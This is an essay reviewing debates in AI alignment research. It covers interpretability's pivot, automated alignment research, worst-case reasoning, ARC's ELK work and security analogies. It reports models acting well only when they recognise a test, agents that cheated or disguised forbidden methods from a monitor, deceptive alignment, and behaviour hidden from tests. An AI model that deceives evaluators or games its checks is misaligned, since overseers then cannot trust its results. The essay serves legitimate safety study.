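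Much of the explanation concerns sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into separate parts that people might understand. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately the parts reproduced the original activity and how few parts that took. The scores improved, but nobody could say how low the error had to be or what a given score would allow anyone to do. The researchers learned more when they tried the tool on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that detectors built from sparse autoencoders would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the detectors mostly didn't. The tool was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows anything about a person or place. The team concluded that this strength didn't justify the effort the field was putting into sparse autoencoders,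 and cut back its own work on them.

It now starts from a concrete aim that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when people test them. Then it picks a task on today's models that gives measurable feedback on that aim, and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, but then they have to show that what they found can do something.

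Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Without the method, the audit would have reported 0%, although 8% may not be the true rate either, because the researchers understood very little of what was going on inside the model and the method only partly suppressed the awareness.

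Nanda and colleagues think the next researcher to join the field will probably do more good with practical tasks, but they don't ask everyone to abandon complete reverse-engineering, which they call "one bet among several". Neel Nanda was blunter in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that the most ambitious version of the research was probably dead. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 people were working full-time on the pragmatic version. Some readers of the post disagreed that such work lowers risk on balance, and Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo debated the question at length in the comments.

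The companies' safety plans have moved in the same direction. Google DeepMind's 2025 technical safety approach includes training methods meant to align a model, along with monitoring and access controls meant to limit the damage if the model is misaligned. OpenAI's published principles and Anthropic's plan also call for several layers of safeguards. In such a plan, each technique only has to reduce the risk somewhat, so showing that one technique can fail isn't enough to show that the whole plan fails.

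### Visible progress

If each technique only has to contribute something, somebody has to judge whether it does. John Wentworth thinks the field judges this badly. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth believes that most alignment researchers similarly work on problems that give visible results instead of those that will decide whether humanity survives.

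His explanation is mostly about selection. Alice and Bob, two imaginary newcomers, each get a small grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Bob is visibly producing something, though it is hard to measure whether his work makes anyone safer. After enough rounds of this, most of the people left in the field will be like Bob.

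Wentworth thinks AI companies choose their safety experts in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build advanced AI first will prefer a thinker whose views seem to permit that over one who says alignment is very hard and racing makes it impossible. He also describes people who glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and turn back to something easier without quite noticing. To remedy this, he proposes recruiting people with about the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate and letting them form their own community.

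Wentworth acknowledges that this kind of selection would fill the field with easy problems whether or not they were the right ones, so it can't by itself show that researchers are looking in the wrong place. He mostly assumes that they are, and refers doubters to other essays, including Soares's review of alignment plans. A reviewer of the post later replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just sensible attention to problems that people can make progress on. In the discussion that followed, Wentworth made an exception for interpretability, which he thought might be on track to deal with the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

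Even so, Bob's case should worry anyone who wants to use the expected-value formula. Somebody has to estimate how much risk his work removes, and the people best placed to do so are Bob, his colleagues and his funders, who are all looking at the same tangible results. Their estimate will probably be too high. Nanda's team also worries that researchers fool themselves, and proposes testing ideas on measurable tasks more often. Wentworth, however, fears that measurable tasks led the field astray, and Nanda's team grants that a measure can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that was lying strategically.

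### AI systems as alignment researchers

Having AI systems do alignment research is now the most important proposal for this argument. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (Joshua Clymer, 2025) described automating safety research as the main plan of many AI companies. The plan fails the security standard almost at once, because people would be trusting systems they don't know how to align to work out how to align the next ones. The expected-value case for it is that AI development will speed up anyway as AI systems take over more of it, and safety research done only by humans would fall behind.

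In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that gives some figures for the benefit. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery, invented facts and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). They asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train each one out of a small open model with about two to seven billion parameters.

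For each kind of misbehaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write it up before seeing any results, train the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and send it for scoring. It could build on what the other four had tried. The rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model or using the test data, and a separate Claude monitor read their code before each run.

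A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well on 40% of a test's questions before training and 85% afterwards, the method had closed 75% of the gap, gaining 45 points of a possible 60. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined their scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking the root, so a method had to improve every test to score at all. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

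According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues then checked whether the agents had merely learned to do well on the tests. The top method for each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour also beat the untrained model on a test the agents didn't know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, to Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model to bring out bad behaviour.

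Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, averaging two and a half years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. Each researcher submitted one idea and never saw how it did, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with a human average of 20% in its announcement, but also mentions that the agents' best method beat the best human one by only 20%.

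The proposal looks strongest on cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing power for training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour.

In a further trial, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that hadn't gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours it had raised the early version's score to 65%, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is closer to what companies would want, which is for each model to help align its successor. But the 65% is a score on a Petri audit, and the agents were working directly to improve that score. Chen and colleagues warn that the audit covers only the ten kinds of misbehaviour, so the result doesn't show that the two versions are about equally well aligned overall.

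A monitor that read the records of all 1,601 attempts found that agents cheated in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They caught the cheating partly because the agents wrote down their intentions, and they don't assume that future agents will.

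### Failures that nobody can score

The experiment worked because good tests already existed for all ten problems. When the agents had only one test to aim at, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. The most serious objection to automated alignment research is that the problems that matter most have no good tests.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had made this objection three months earlier, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They assume for the sake of argument that the AI systems doing the research are not secretly plotting anything. They worry about tasks that have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what a set of test results implies about how a much more capable system will behave once it has real power, and nobody can check the answer by giving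 the system that power and waiting to see.

Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes on tasks like this to be harder to find than a human researcher's. If people train an AI by rewarding research they approve of, the errors that survive will be the ones people don't notice. Some will be errors that no human would make. For instance, an AI might save a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test" and so tip off the model taking it. AI systems can also produce far more research than anyone has time to read.

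Combining the results is a separate problem. Suppose the odds that a new model is scheming start out even, and ten papers each halve them. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at 33%, or they may provide none. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share an assumption because they share their training and many of their habits. Chen and colleagues' agents showed some of this similarity, since 98% of the methods they proposed for flattery used the same published technique.

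In most sciences, later experiments would expose such an error. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light waves, and nobody was harmed before experiment and a better theory corrected them. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

Small examples of the gap between a measure and its purpose already exist. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three such projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents trying to raise a score often misunderstood the spirit of an alignment task and sometimes cheated brazenly. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed code changes, written up in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often misread what had happened.

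Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They chose measurable problems partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that the others were dangerous to automate, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. An earlier version of their report had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

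In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests using AI systems to do a huge amount of ordinary experimental work on methods of evaluating research, such as techniques for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. People could then use the better methods to check work on the harder, less measurable problems. A reply to the essay objects that even ordinary experiments depend on judgement that no experiment supplies, because researchers often aren't measuring what they think they are.

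The formula can include all of this. Suppose that of the 20% baseline risk in the running example, 8 percentage points come from testable failures and 12 from untestable ones. If automated research removes half of the testable risk, the total falls to 16%, at very little cost. If Carlsmith is right, some of the untestable risk will go as well. But if impressive results persuade developers to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back, the untestable risk will grow, and if it reaches 16 points, the total will be back at 20%. The August experiment is good evidence that AI systems can reduce the testable risk, but almost no evidence about the untestable risk.

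## Using worst-case reasoning for some questions and not others

Someone can assume the worst in one argument and accept merely better odds in another without being inconsistent. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* in 2021 after noticing that he had been mixing up two arguments for pessimism. He lists six reasons for assuming that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. Some are reasons to believe that it will, but others are only reasons to work on the cases where it does. Those can appeal even to people who expect things to turn out fine.

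For most of them, Shlegeris also suggests how somebody should answer the complaint that their scenario is far-fetched. The answers differ a good deal.

### Six reasons to assume the worst

Shlegeris agrees most with Yudkowsky about situations where something is optimising against people. He imagines an unaligned AI that proposes actions to a team of ten smart humans, who check each one for hidden traps. He expects the AI to find something harmful that all ten miss. He accepts that such an action would be very strange, but argues that a powerful process is selecting for actions like it. To persuade him otherwise, a critic would have to argue that there is no such selection, or that such actions don't exist or are too hard to find. He thinks people in this situation should search hard for systems they can strongly argue are infallible.

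A process can also produce bad results without being aimed at them, if most of the results it can reach are bad. Shlegeris takes his example from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In that paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training has more paths to deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, than to robust alignment. Gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its errors, isn't aimed at producing a misaligned model, but it probably will if most of the models it can find are misaligned. If half of them were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of surviving. Somebody who makes this argument should say that the scenario is about as likely as they claimed and offer to argue about the distribution of models, rather than concede that it is far-fetched.

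These were the two arguments that Shlegeris had mixed up, and they lead to very different conclusions about partial progress. Suppose a misaligned AI knows 100 ways to get past a review, and its developers block 99 of them. The AI uses the last one, so they have gained almost nothing. Now suppose that training is equally likely to produce any of 100 models, 20 of them misaligned, and that a change to the training rules out 19 of those 20. One of the remaining 81 is misaligned, and the risk has fallen from 20% to about 1.2%. A model that training never produces can't do anything to get itself produced, so it matters how common such models are, and not merely whether they exist. (Researchers disagree about how far real training resembles either case.)

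Shlegeris's next reason comes from cryptography. When cryptographers were inventing public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key, they assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message. In Shlegeris's account, this assumption was unrealistically pessimistic, since usually nobody is listening, but it was convenient because it was simple and either outcome would be useful. A method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works in every easier situation. If no such method exists, people learn that they have to keep eavesdroppers away by some other means.

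Alignment researchers sometimes work in the same way. Some design training methods on the assumption that nobody will have any tools for interpreting a model. They don't believe this, but they want an alternative to relying on interpretability. Others look for methods that a developer could adopt without falling behind its rivals, even though they expect at least some useful coordination between developers. If somebody calls these assumptions far-fetched, the researcher can agree and reply that a solution will probably work however the facts turn out. In Shlegeris's account, the researcher adds that nobody has yet shown that the assumptions make the problem impossible. One reader of the post, whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, expected that most such assumptions would make it impossible.

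People may also plan for bad scenarios because their work can make more difference there. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can often do more good by preparing for a world where the risk is 50% than for one where it is 1% and little remains to be fixed. According to Shlegeris, many prominent alignment researchers think this way, as do people who work on catastrophic biological risks. They can readily admit that the scenario is worse than they expect. But for someone who expects catastrophe, the same reasoning favours planning for scenarios that are better than expected.

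Some risks matter only because there are so many of them. Shlegeris thinks a terrorist is unlikely to join the team that labels an AGI's training data and poison the data. But he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible, and a good outcome may require that none of them happens. If each had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5%. Shlegeris calls the habit of eliminating such risks "Murphyjitsu", and someone can do it while believing that each one probably won't happen.

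The last reason, which Ryan Greenblatt suggested, is that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. Shlegeris gives it one sentence, with no example and no reply to the sceptic. It is also the weakest reason for assuming the worst, because a team whose projects usually take twice as long as it forecasts should double its forecasts rather than assume it will never finish.

### Expecting the worst and working on it

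Mary Phuong, an AI safety researcher who made suggestions for the post, proposed dividing the issue into two questions. The first is when people should believe that things will go badly because that is what will actually happen. The second is when they should focus their efforts on the worlds where things go badly.

An adversary is a reason to expect things to go badly, and so is a range of outcomes that are mostly bad. People's optimism about their plans is another, although it supports only a modest correction. The cryptographer and the researcher looking for leverage use worst-case reasoning to decide what to work on. Murphyjitsu falls somewhere between predicting what will happen and deciding what to work on, because a person who doesn't expect any one of the 100 scenarios may still reasonably expect something on the list to go wrong.

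People who miss the distinction can mistake a working assumption for a forecast. A team can assume it will have no interpretability tools however well interpretability is going, but a funder who hears this might conclude that the team thinks interpretability is hopeless and stop funding it elsewhere. The assumption also doesn't help a developer decide whether to rely on a system, which requires an answer to Phuong's first question. If an adversary really is searching for a way through, one unblocked path is almost enough to predict failure, so the security standard follows.

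One reviewer of Shlegeris's post called it "a list of things with no clear through-line". The reviewer thought the planning fallacy looked like an afterthought, and that Shlegeris had only listed things to say when challenged instead of explaining any deep differences between the arguments. Another reader said the post had revealed a confusion they didn't know they had, and gave them a good framework for thinking about it.

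The complaint about the planning fallacy is fair, and Phuong's two questions, which come closest to organising the post, appear only in its closing lines. But the replies do reflect a real difference, because different evidence would defeat each argument. Evidence that training rarely produces deceptive models would greatly weaken the claim that most outcomes are bad, but it wouldn't matter to someone reasoning like the cryptographer. A proof that no method can work without interpretability would lead that person to look for another problem, but it wouldn't make anyone's forecast less pessimistic.

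Expected value could also be the missing principle for deciding when to use worst-case reasoning, though Shlegeris doesn't say so. An adversary raises the probability that a flaw leads to harm, a general solution is useful in many possible worlds, and a lot of small risks can add up to a large one. On this reading, worst-case reasoning is often a quick way to reach the same answer as a careful estimate. Defenders of the security standard could reply that worst-case reasoning is the only option when nobody can make that estimate.

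### The builder and the breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research organisation, made worst-case reasoning a working method. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the method as a game. A builder proposes a way to train an AI, and a breaker tries to describe a case in which the proposal would fail. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to propose something else.

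They play it using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI contains a predictor that predicts what the security camera would show if the AI took a given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks good to them. But a video can look good either because the diamond is safe or because somebody has replaced it with a fake and tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using that information.

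People can't label examples of tampering that they can't detect, so the builder starts with the obvious strategy of training the reporter only on easy cases. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything it does. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly.

The breaker then specifies a test case in which the predictor and the people watching both reason with Bayes nets (models that link many variables by probabilities), but their nets contain different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, whereas people have one for where the diamond is. The builder says a good reporter would look up the contents of every point in the predictor's net and convert them into the human variable, so if the diamond were in a robber's bag, the reporter would say so. Christiano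 and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

The breaker replies with a different reporter, the human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. In the easy cases people are always right, so the two reporters give identical answers and the training doesn't favour the honest one. If the people labelling the data made a mistake, the training would favour the human simulator, because it would copy the mistake. Once a more capable AI finds a way to swap the diamond without any visible sign, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

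The builder can still argue that the breaker's scenario is impossible, but not that it is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues admit that no real predictor would reason with one tidy Bayes net, but the strategy must still work in that scenario if it could happen. The breaker has to describe a clear failure, in which the model understands the question, gives an unmistakably wrong answer, and has the information to know that it is wrong. The breaker has done so here, so the builder loses the round.

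The next proposals all respond to that loss. The builder could have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the data. If there are 100 weaknesses in the camera's software and the operator exploits number 9, an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will give the wrong answer, and so will a reporter that imitates the observer. The breaker counters with a reporter that checks all 100 but misses an attack based on physics that no human knows. The builder then brings in AI assistants to teach people the physics. The breaker answers that gradient descent might discover things with less computation than any process that also has to explain them to people, so human understanding would lag behind unless developers used far more computing power. Finally, the builder searches directly for whatever model of the world would help people predict best, and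 the breaker suggests that this model might not contain anything corresponding to a diamond.

None of these proposals survived, but they led Christiano and colleagues to a much more specific problem, which they call ontology identification: how to find the things people care about inside a model that divides up the world differently. They still expected even some of the simplest rejected strategies to play a role in a practical attempt at alignment, and ARC conceded in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the failures "may or may not come up in practice". If training on easy questions had, say, an even chance of producing the direct translator, it would be well worth doing, even though it would still lose the game.

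Christiano has described his research as alternating between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a story about how it fails. He counts a story as plausible if it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world, however odd it sounds. Filling in the details sometimes rules a story out. In one story, an AI simulated the world at the level of basic physics, but he realised that the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself. He then found that a less extreme version of the story caused the same problem for the algorithm.

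He gave two main reasons for working this way. Methods that succeed with human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning, and finding a flaw on paper is much faster than waiting for an experiment. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experimental work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to continue in parallel. Even a strategy that beat every breaker would need years of practical testing.

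### What ARC did next

Christiano and colleagues had hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC kept the example of the diamond and the vault but tried instead to detect when a model's prediction looks normal but arises for an unusual reason. By the time it published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* in 2024, ARC had dropped most of the strategies in the original report. An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the 2026 agenda, that nobody has managed to turn anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is mostly on hold.

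ARC now concentrates on estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. The ordinary way is to run the model on random inputs and count, which is hopeless for very rare events. *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. Its probability is:

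**10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18**

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe by watching only for catastrophes would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million samples in total.

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for any neural network. Estimating a network's average output by sampling *n* random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by *n*. ARC's "matching sampling principle" holds that an algorithm given a suitable explanation of the network's structure can do at least as well in roughly the same time, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble the ones it has checked. The explanation may be as long as the network, and no human needs to be able to read it.

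So far the evidence comes mostly from simple cases. ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats random sampling on wide networks of a basic type, but only on untrained networks with random weights. In an earlier study of small language models, a method inspired by ARC's theory beat random sampling but not methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare behaviour.

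Worst-case reasoning still affects the design. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does with each input. If a model's weights could be scrambled in this way, nobody could find a hidden danger by inspecting the finished model. ARC therefore plans to build up its explanation during training, while the model's structure is still forming. The possibility of scrambling is reason enough to choose this design over inspecting the finished model, even if nobody thinks real models are scrambled.

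A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 had become very sceptical that the agenda could work, though he thought it might produce a useful practical technique. Christiano (2026) is more hopeful. *Returning to ARC* uses an expected-value calculation to explain why he has come back to lead the organisation. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC as the most promising single backup for that case. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

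Christiano uses worst-case reasoning to choose the target and expected value to decide whether the target is worth pursuing. ARC wants a method that would work however AI systems generalise, and he recommends working on it even though it will probably fall short. He also sees value in research on existing methods, because developers might apply them badly even if they could work in principle. He thinks reducing that danger is the natural choice for most technical people.

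One commenter on Christiano's announcement thought he was too generous, and saw no current technique with a real chance of working on much more capable systems. If the commenter is right, the 20–30% figure is much too low, and a backup with the same chance of success would be worth more than Christiano claims.

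## Is anything searching for the failure?

Worst-case reasoning is easiest to justify when something is looking for the case in which a safeguard fails. An advocate and a critic can agree that a failure path exists, and even on how narrow it is, but still disagree enormously about the danger because the advocate imagines a system reaching the path by accident and the critic imagines something searching for it.

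### One case in a million

Suppose a safeguard fails in one case in a million. If the system meets a single case at random, the risk is 0.0001%. Now suppose that a search draws a million cases at random and acts on any failure it finds. It comes up empty only if all million cases are harmless, so the risk is:

**1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63**

The safeguard hasn't changed, but the risk has gone from 0.0001% to about 63%. The risk would be about 0.1% for a search of a thousand cases and more than 99.99% for a search of ten million. An attacker who learns from each attempt needs far fewer attempts than these blind searches, which is why a program can be insecure even if its bad inputs are extremely rare.

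If people use the safeguard a million times over several years of ordinary use, and each use is a random case, there is again a 63% chance of at least one failure. When one failure would be a catastrophe, such heavy use is as dangerous as this search. But people can count how often they use something, and smaller failures may warn them. A search can go through its million cases during one decision, and nobody sees the cases it discards.

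The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the search "acts on any failure it finds". Suppose instead that the search picks the best of its million cases by some measure unrelated to failure, such as the length of an answer. The case it picks is still a failure only one time in a million. The risk rises towards 63% if failures tend to score well on the measure, and falls below one in a million if they tend to score badly. AI training obviously involves a search, but people also need to know whether that search favours the cases they are worried about.

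### Extreme results without an enemy

A search can favour failures even if nobody wants them. Scott Garrabrant made this point in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A number picked at random is above 4 only about 0.003% of the time. But among a million such numbers, about 32 will be above 4 on average, so somebody who picks the largest will almost certainly get one of these, even if they only wanted a large number and not one above 4 in particular.

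Garrabrant's other example concerns small errors in a target. Given some random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, one rule picks the number furthest from 0.499, and another picks the number furthest from 0.501. With ten numbers, the first rule picks a number above 0.499 about 51% of the time, and the second picks a number above 0.501 about 49% of the time, a difference hardly anyone would notice. With a million numbers, the first rule almost always picks a number very close to 1, and the second almost always picks a number very close to 0. In the same way, an AI system with a slightly wrong goal might behave much like one with the right goal until it becomes good at pursuing its goal.

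Garrabrant thinks this is why alignment needs a mathematician's precision as well as a scientist's experiments. He illustrates the difference with the number 82,000, which consists entirely of 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody knows whether any number above 1 also has this property in base 6. A mathematician calls the question open, while a scientist says there is clearly no such number, because the odds shrink rapidly as numbers get longer and people have checked every number up to 2,000 digits. If he had to choose, Garrabrant would trust the scientist and have the world destroyed if such a number exists, rather than accept a 1% risk of destroying it.

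Garrabrant would take a scientist's approach to an asteroid or a plague, but not to AI. Scientists are good at telling 0.01% from 99.99%, while mathematicians are good at telling 99.99% from 100%, a gap that matters much more once something optimises hard. He calls certainty that an AI is safe an "impossibly high standard", but he wants the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines and rockets.

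One reader objected that the puzzle supports the opposite conclusion, because even a superintelligence won't find the number if it doesn't exist. The reader is right that a search can only find failures that exist. So when something is searching for a proposal's failures, evidence that a whole class of failures is impossible is worth much more than evidence that such failures are rare.

In *Alignment Newsletter #13*, Rohin Shah (2018), then a doctoral student at Berkeley, agreed with Garrabrant about an AI vastly smarter than people. But he pointed out that humans often optimise against each other and still keep each other in check fairly well without deeply understanding how people work. He suggested that people might preserve that balance as AI systems gradually improved. Rob Bensinger replied that protecting software from human attackers already takes the same kind of thinking, and that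 the main difference is that failures against humans usually do much less harm. Shah accepted this, but he doubted that the AI systems people actually deploy would look like single agents pursuing particular preferences.

### Pope's objection to the security analogy

In 2023, Quintin Pope, who thinks alignment is much easier than Yudkowsky does, argued that computer security is the wrong model for most of it. He wrote that most human activities aren't like computer security, and that machine learning is so strange that intuitions from other fields often mislead people. Somebody who randomly adds parts to an encryption scheme will eventually get hacked, he argued, but neural networks tolerate a surprising amount of rearrangement.

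Pope's main argument contrasts attackers with gradient descent. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will study the other 1% and adapt, and soon the product will block almost none. But gradient descent won't change its own tendencies to make an alignment technique less effective. Pope therefore counts a technique that produces a model with good values 99% of the time as very close to a full solution, and he suggests that developers could raise the 99% further by training several models and having them check each other.

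Pope also doubts that optimising a system for something makes the system want it. Water runs downhill, which reduces its gravitational potential energy, but it doesn't dig out lakebeds to reduce it further. He thinks language models are similar. Developers train them to predict text, but when a prompt gives a model influence over its future training data, the model doesn't simply choose the most predictable text. If he is right, training can search hard for good predictors without creating anything that searches for ways around its developers.

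Pope also rejects the requirement of perfect robustness. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make any human act badly, but people don't conclude that all humans are misaligned. Decent people try to avoid situations that would make them act badly, and Pope expects an AI with good values to avoid inputs that would corrupt it. In 2023 users were looking for such inputs to jailbreak ChatGPT, and he pointed out that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself.

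Pope concedes that some parts of alignment involve adversaries, such as users or an AI that has already become misaligned. But a misaligned AI that doesn't exist yet can't sabotage the work meant to prevent it, so he argues that researchers should aim for methods that don't produce hostile systems in the first place. He notes that Yudkowsky wants this too but thinks it is much harder to do.

If Pope is right, a critic's failure path is also weaker evidence than it would be in security. A hacker who claims to have broken into a system can usually prove it, but in alignment people often can't agree whether anything has broken. Pope's example is "optimization demons", hypothetical patterns that exploit flaws in a training process to keep themselves going and take it over. Somebody built a small artificial case with 16 dimensions in which gradient descent produced one. About two and a half years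 later, Ulisse Mini tried a version with 1,000 dimensions and got very different results, which weakly suggested that more dimensions make demons less likely. Real networks have vastly more than 1,000, so neither result settled the matter. Applying the security standard means judging whether a failure path is plausible, and people still disagreed about that after these experiments.

### Where the search could come from

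One reader asked how Pope would explain AI systems that exploit mistakes in their instructions. Pope answered that alignment researchers should be working on preventing this, but that the principles governing how often training produces such behaviour aren't an adversary. He thought researchers had already made enormous progress, mostly by starting from large pretrained models, which tend to generalise sensibly from a few examples.

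The reader accepted that training isn't trying to trick anybody, but replied that it still searches possible programs for one that scores well. Whether the program it finds is an adversary depends on the score and the training data, and the reader expected most choices of these to miss the narrow target of an aligned AI. Developers would therefore need security mindset when they choose what to train for, well before any adversary exists. The underlying disagreement was about how often failures score well, and neither side offered a figure.

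Another reply concerned what happens after training. An alignment technique that works because the model isn't thinking about it may not work on a model that is. A chatbot answering one question has little reason to look for gaps in its restrictions. An agent with a goal that takes weeks to achieve may find that its restrictions rule out some of the best plans, and getting around those restrictions would then help with almost any goal it has.

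Developers can also supply the search themselves. Suppose they find some bad behaviour with a test and keep revising the training until the test comes out clean. Each revision has a 10% chance of removing the behaviour and a 1% chance of only hiding it from the test. Otherwise nothing changes and they try again. When the test finally comes out clean, the chance that the behaviour is still there is:

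**1% ÷ (10% + 1%) ≈ 9%**

The stopping rule raises a 1% chance per attempt to a 9% chance overall. If real fixes were as hard to find as disguises, the overall chance would be 50%. This example involves no hostile intelligence, and the developers sincerely want to remove the problem. Pope's comparison holds best when developers use a technique once and then judge the result with a test that played no part in the training.

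### Avoiding an adversary or defending against one

Shah had a similar argument in late 2019 over whether to secure AI systems or to avoid needing security. He had claimed that better understanding of AI is good even if it speeds up AI development, because people build things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* answered with the example of a prison where inmates do odd jobs. Once guards can see what happens in office block 17, they can reward good work there and punish plotting. The work improves, but inmates who planned to dig a tunnel in block 17 dig it in block 18 instead. Partial transparency might likewise make AI systems more useful without making them more secure. Shah added that if developers use transparency tools during training, they select for models whose bad reasoning the tools can't detect.

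The essay also criticised a remark by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had said that only a rather incompetent designer would be unable to add new terms to an AI's objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. Adding terms afterwards may be fine for accidents, but when a government's computers are insecure, an attacker may already be inside and acting by the time anyone notices.

Shah agreed that people facing a powerful adversary need security. He thought they should try almost everything else first, starting with AI systems that are trying to do what people want. He listed several ways they might never need to face such an adversary:

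- Governments and companies could agree not to build the most powerful systems, or to limit what kinds they build.
- Very capable AI might turn out not to have explicit goals.
- AI might make people more capable too, so that it never gets far ahead of them.
- People might align systems slightly smarter than themselves, and those systems could help align the next ones.
- Fixing each problem as it appeared might turn out to be enough, although Shah disliked this argument because nobody had said exactly what counts as a quick fix.

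He still wanted very low failure rates. If a detector misses a hostile system by chance, that system may resist the developers' attempts to correct the mistake. But low failure rates are easier to achieve, and to check, when nothing is trying to avoid the detector. Shah assumed gradual progress, and said he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump. In an interview that August, he had guessed very roughly that there was a 90% chance AI wouldn't cause human extinction by optimising against people, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future.

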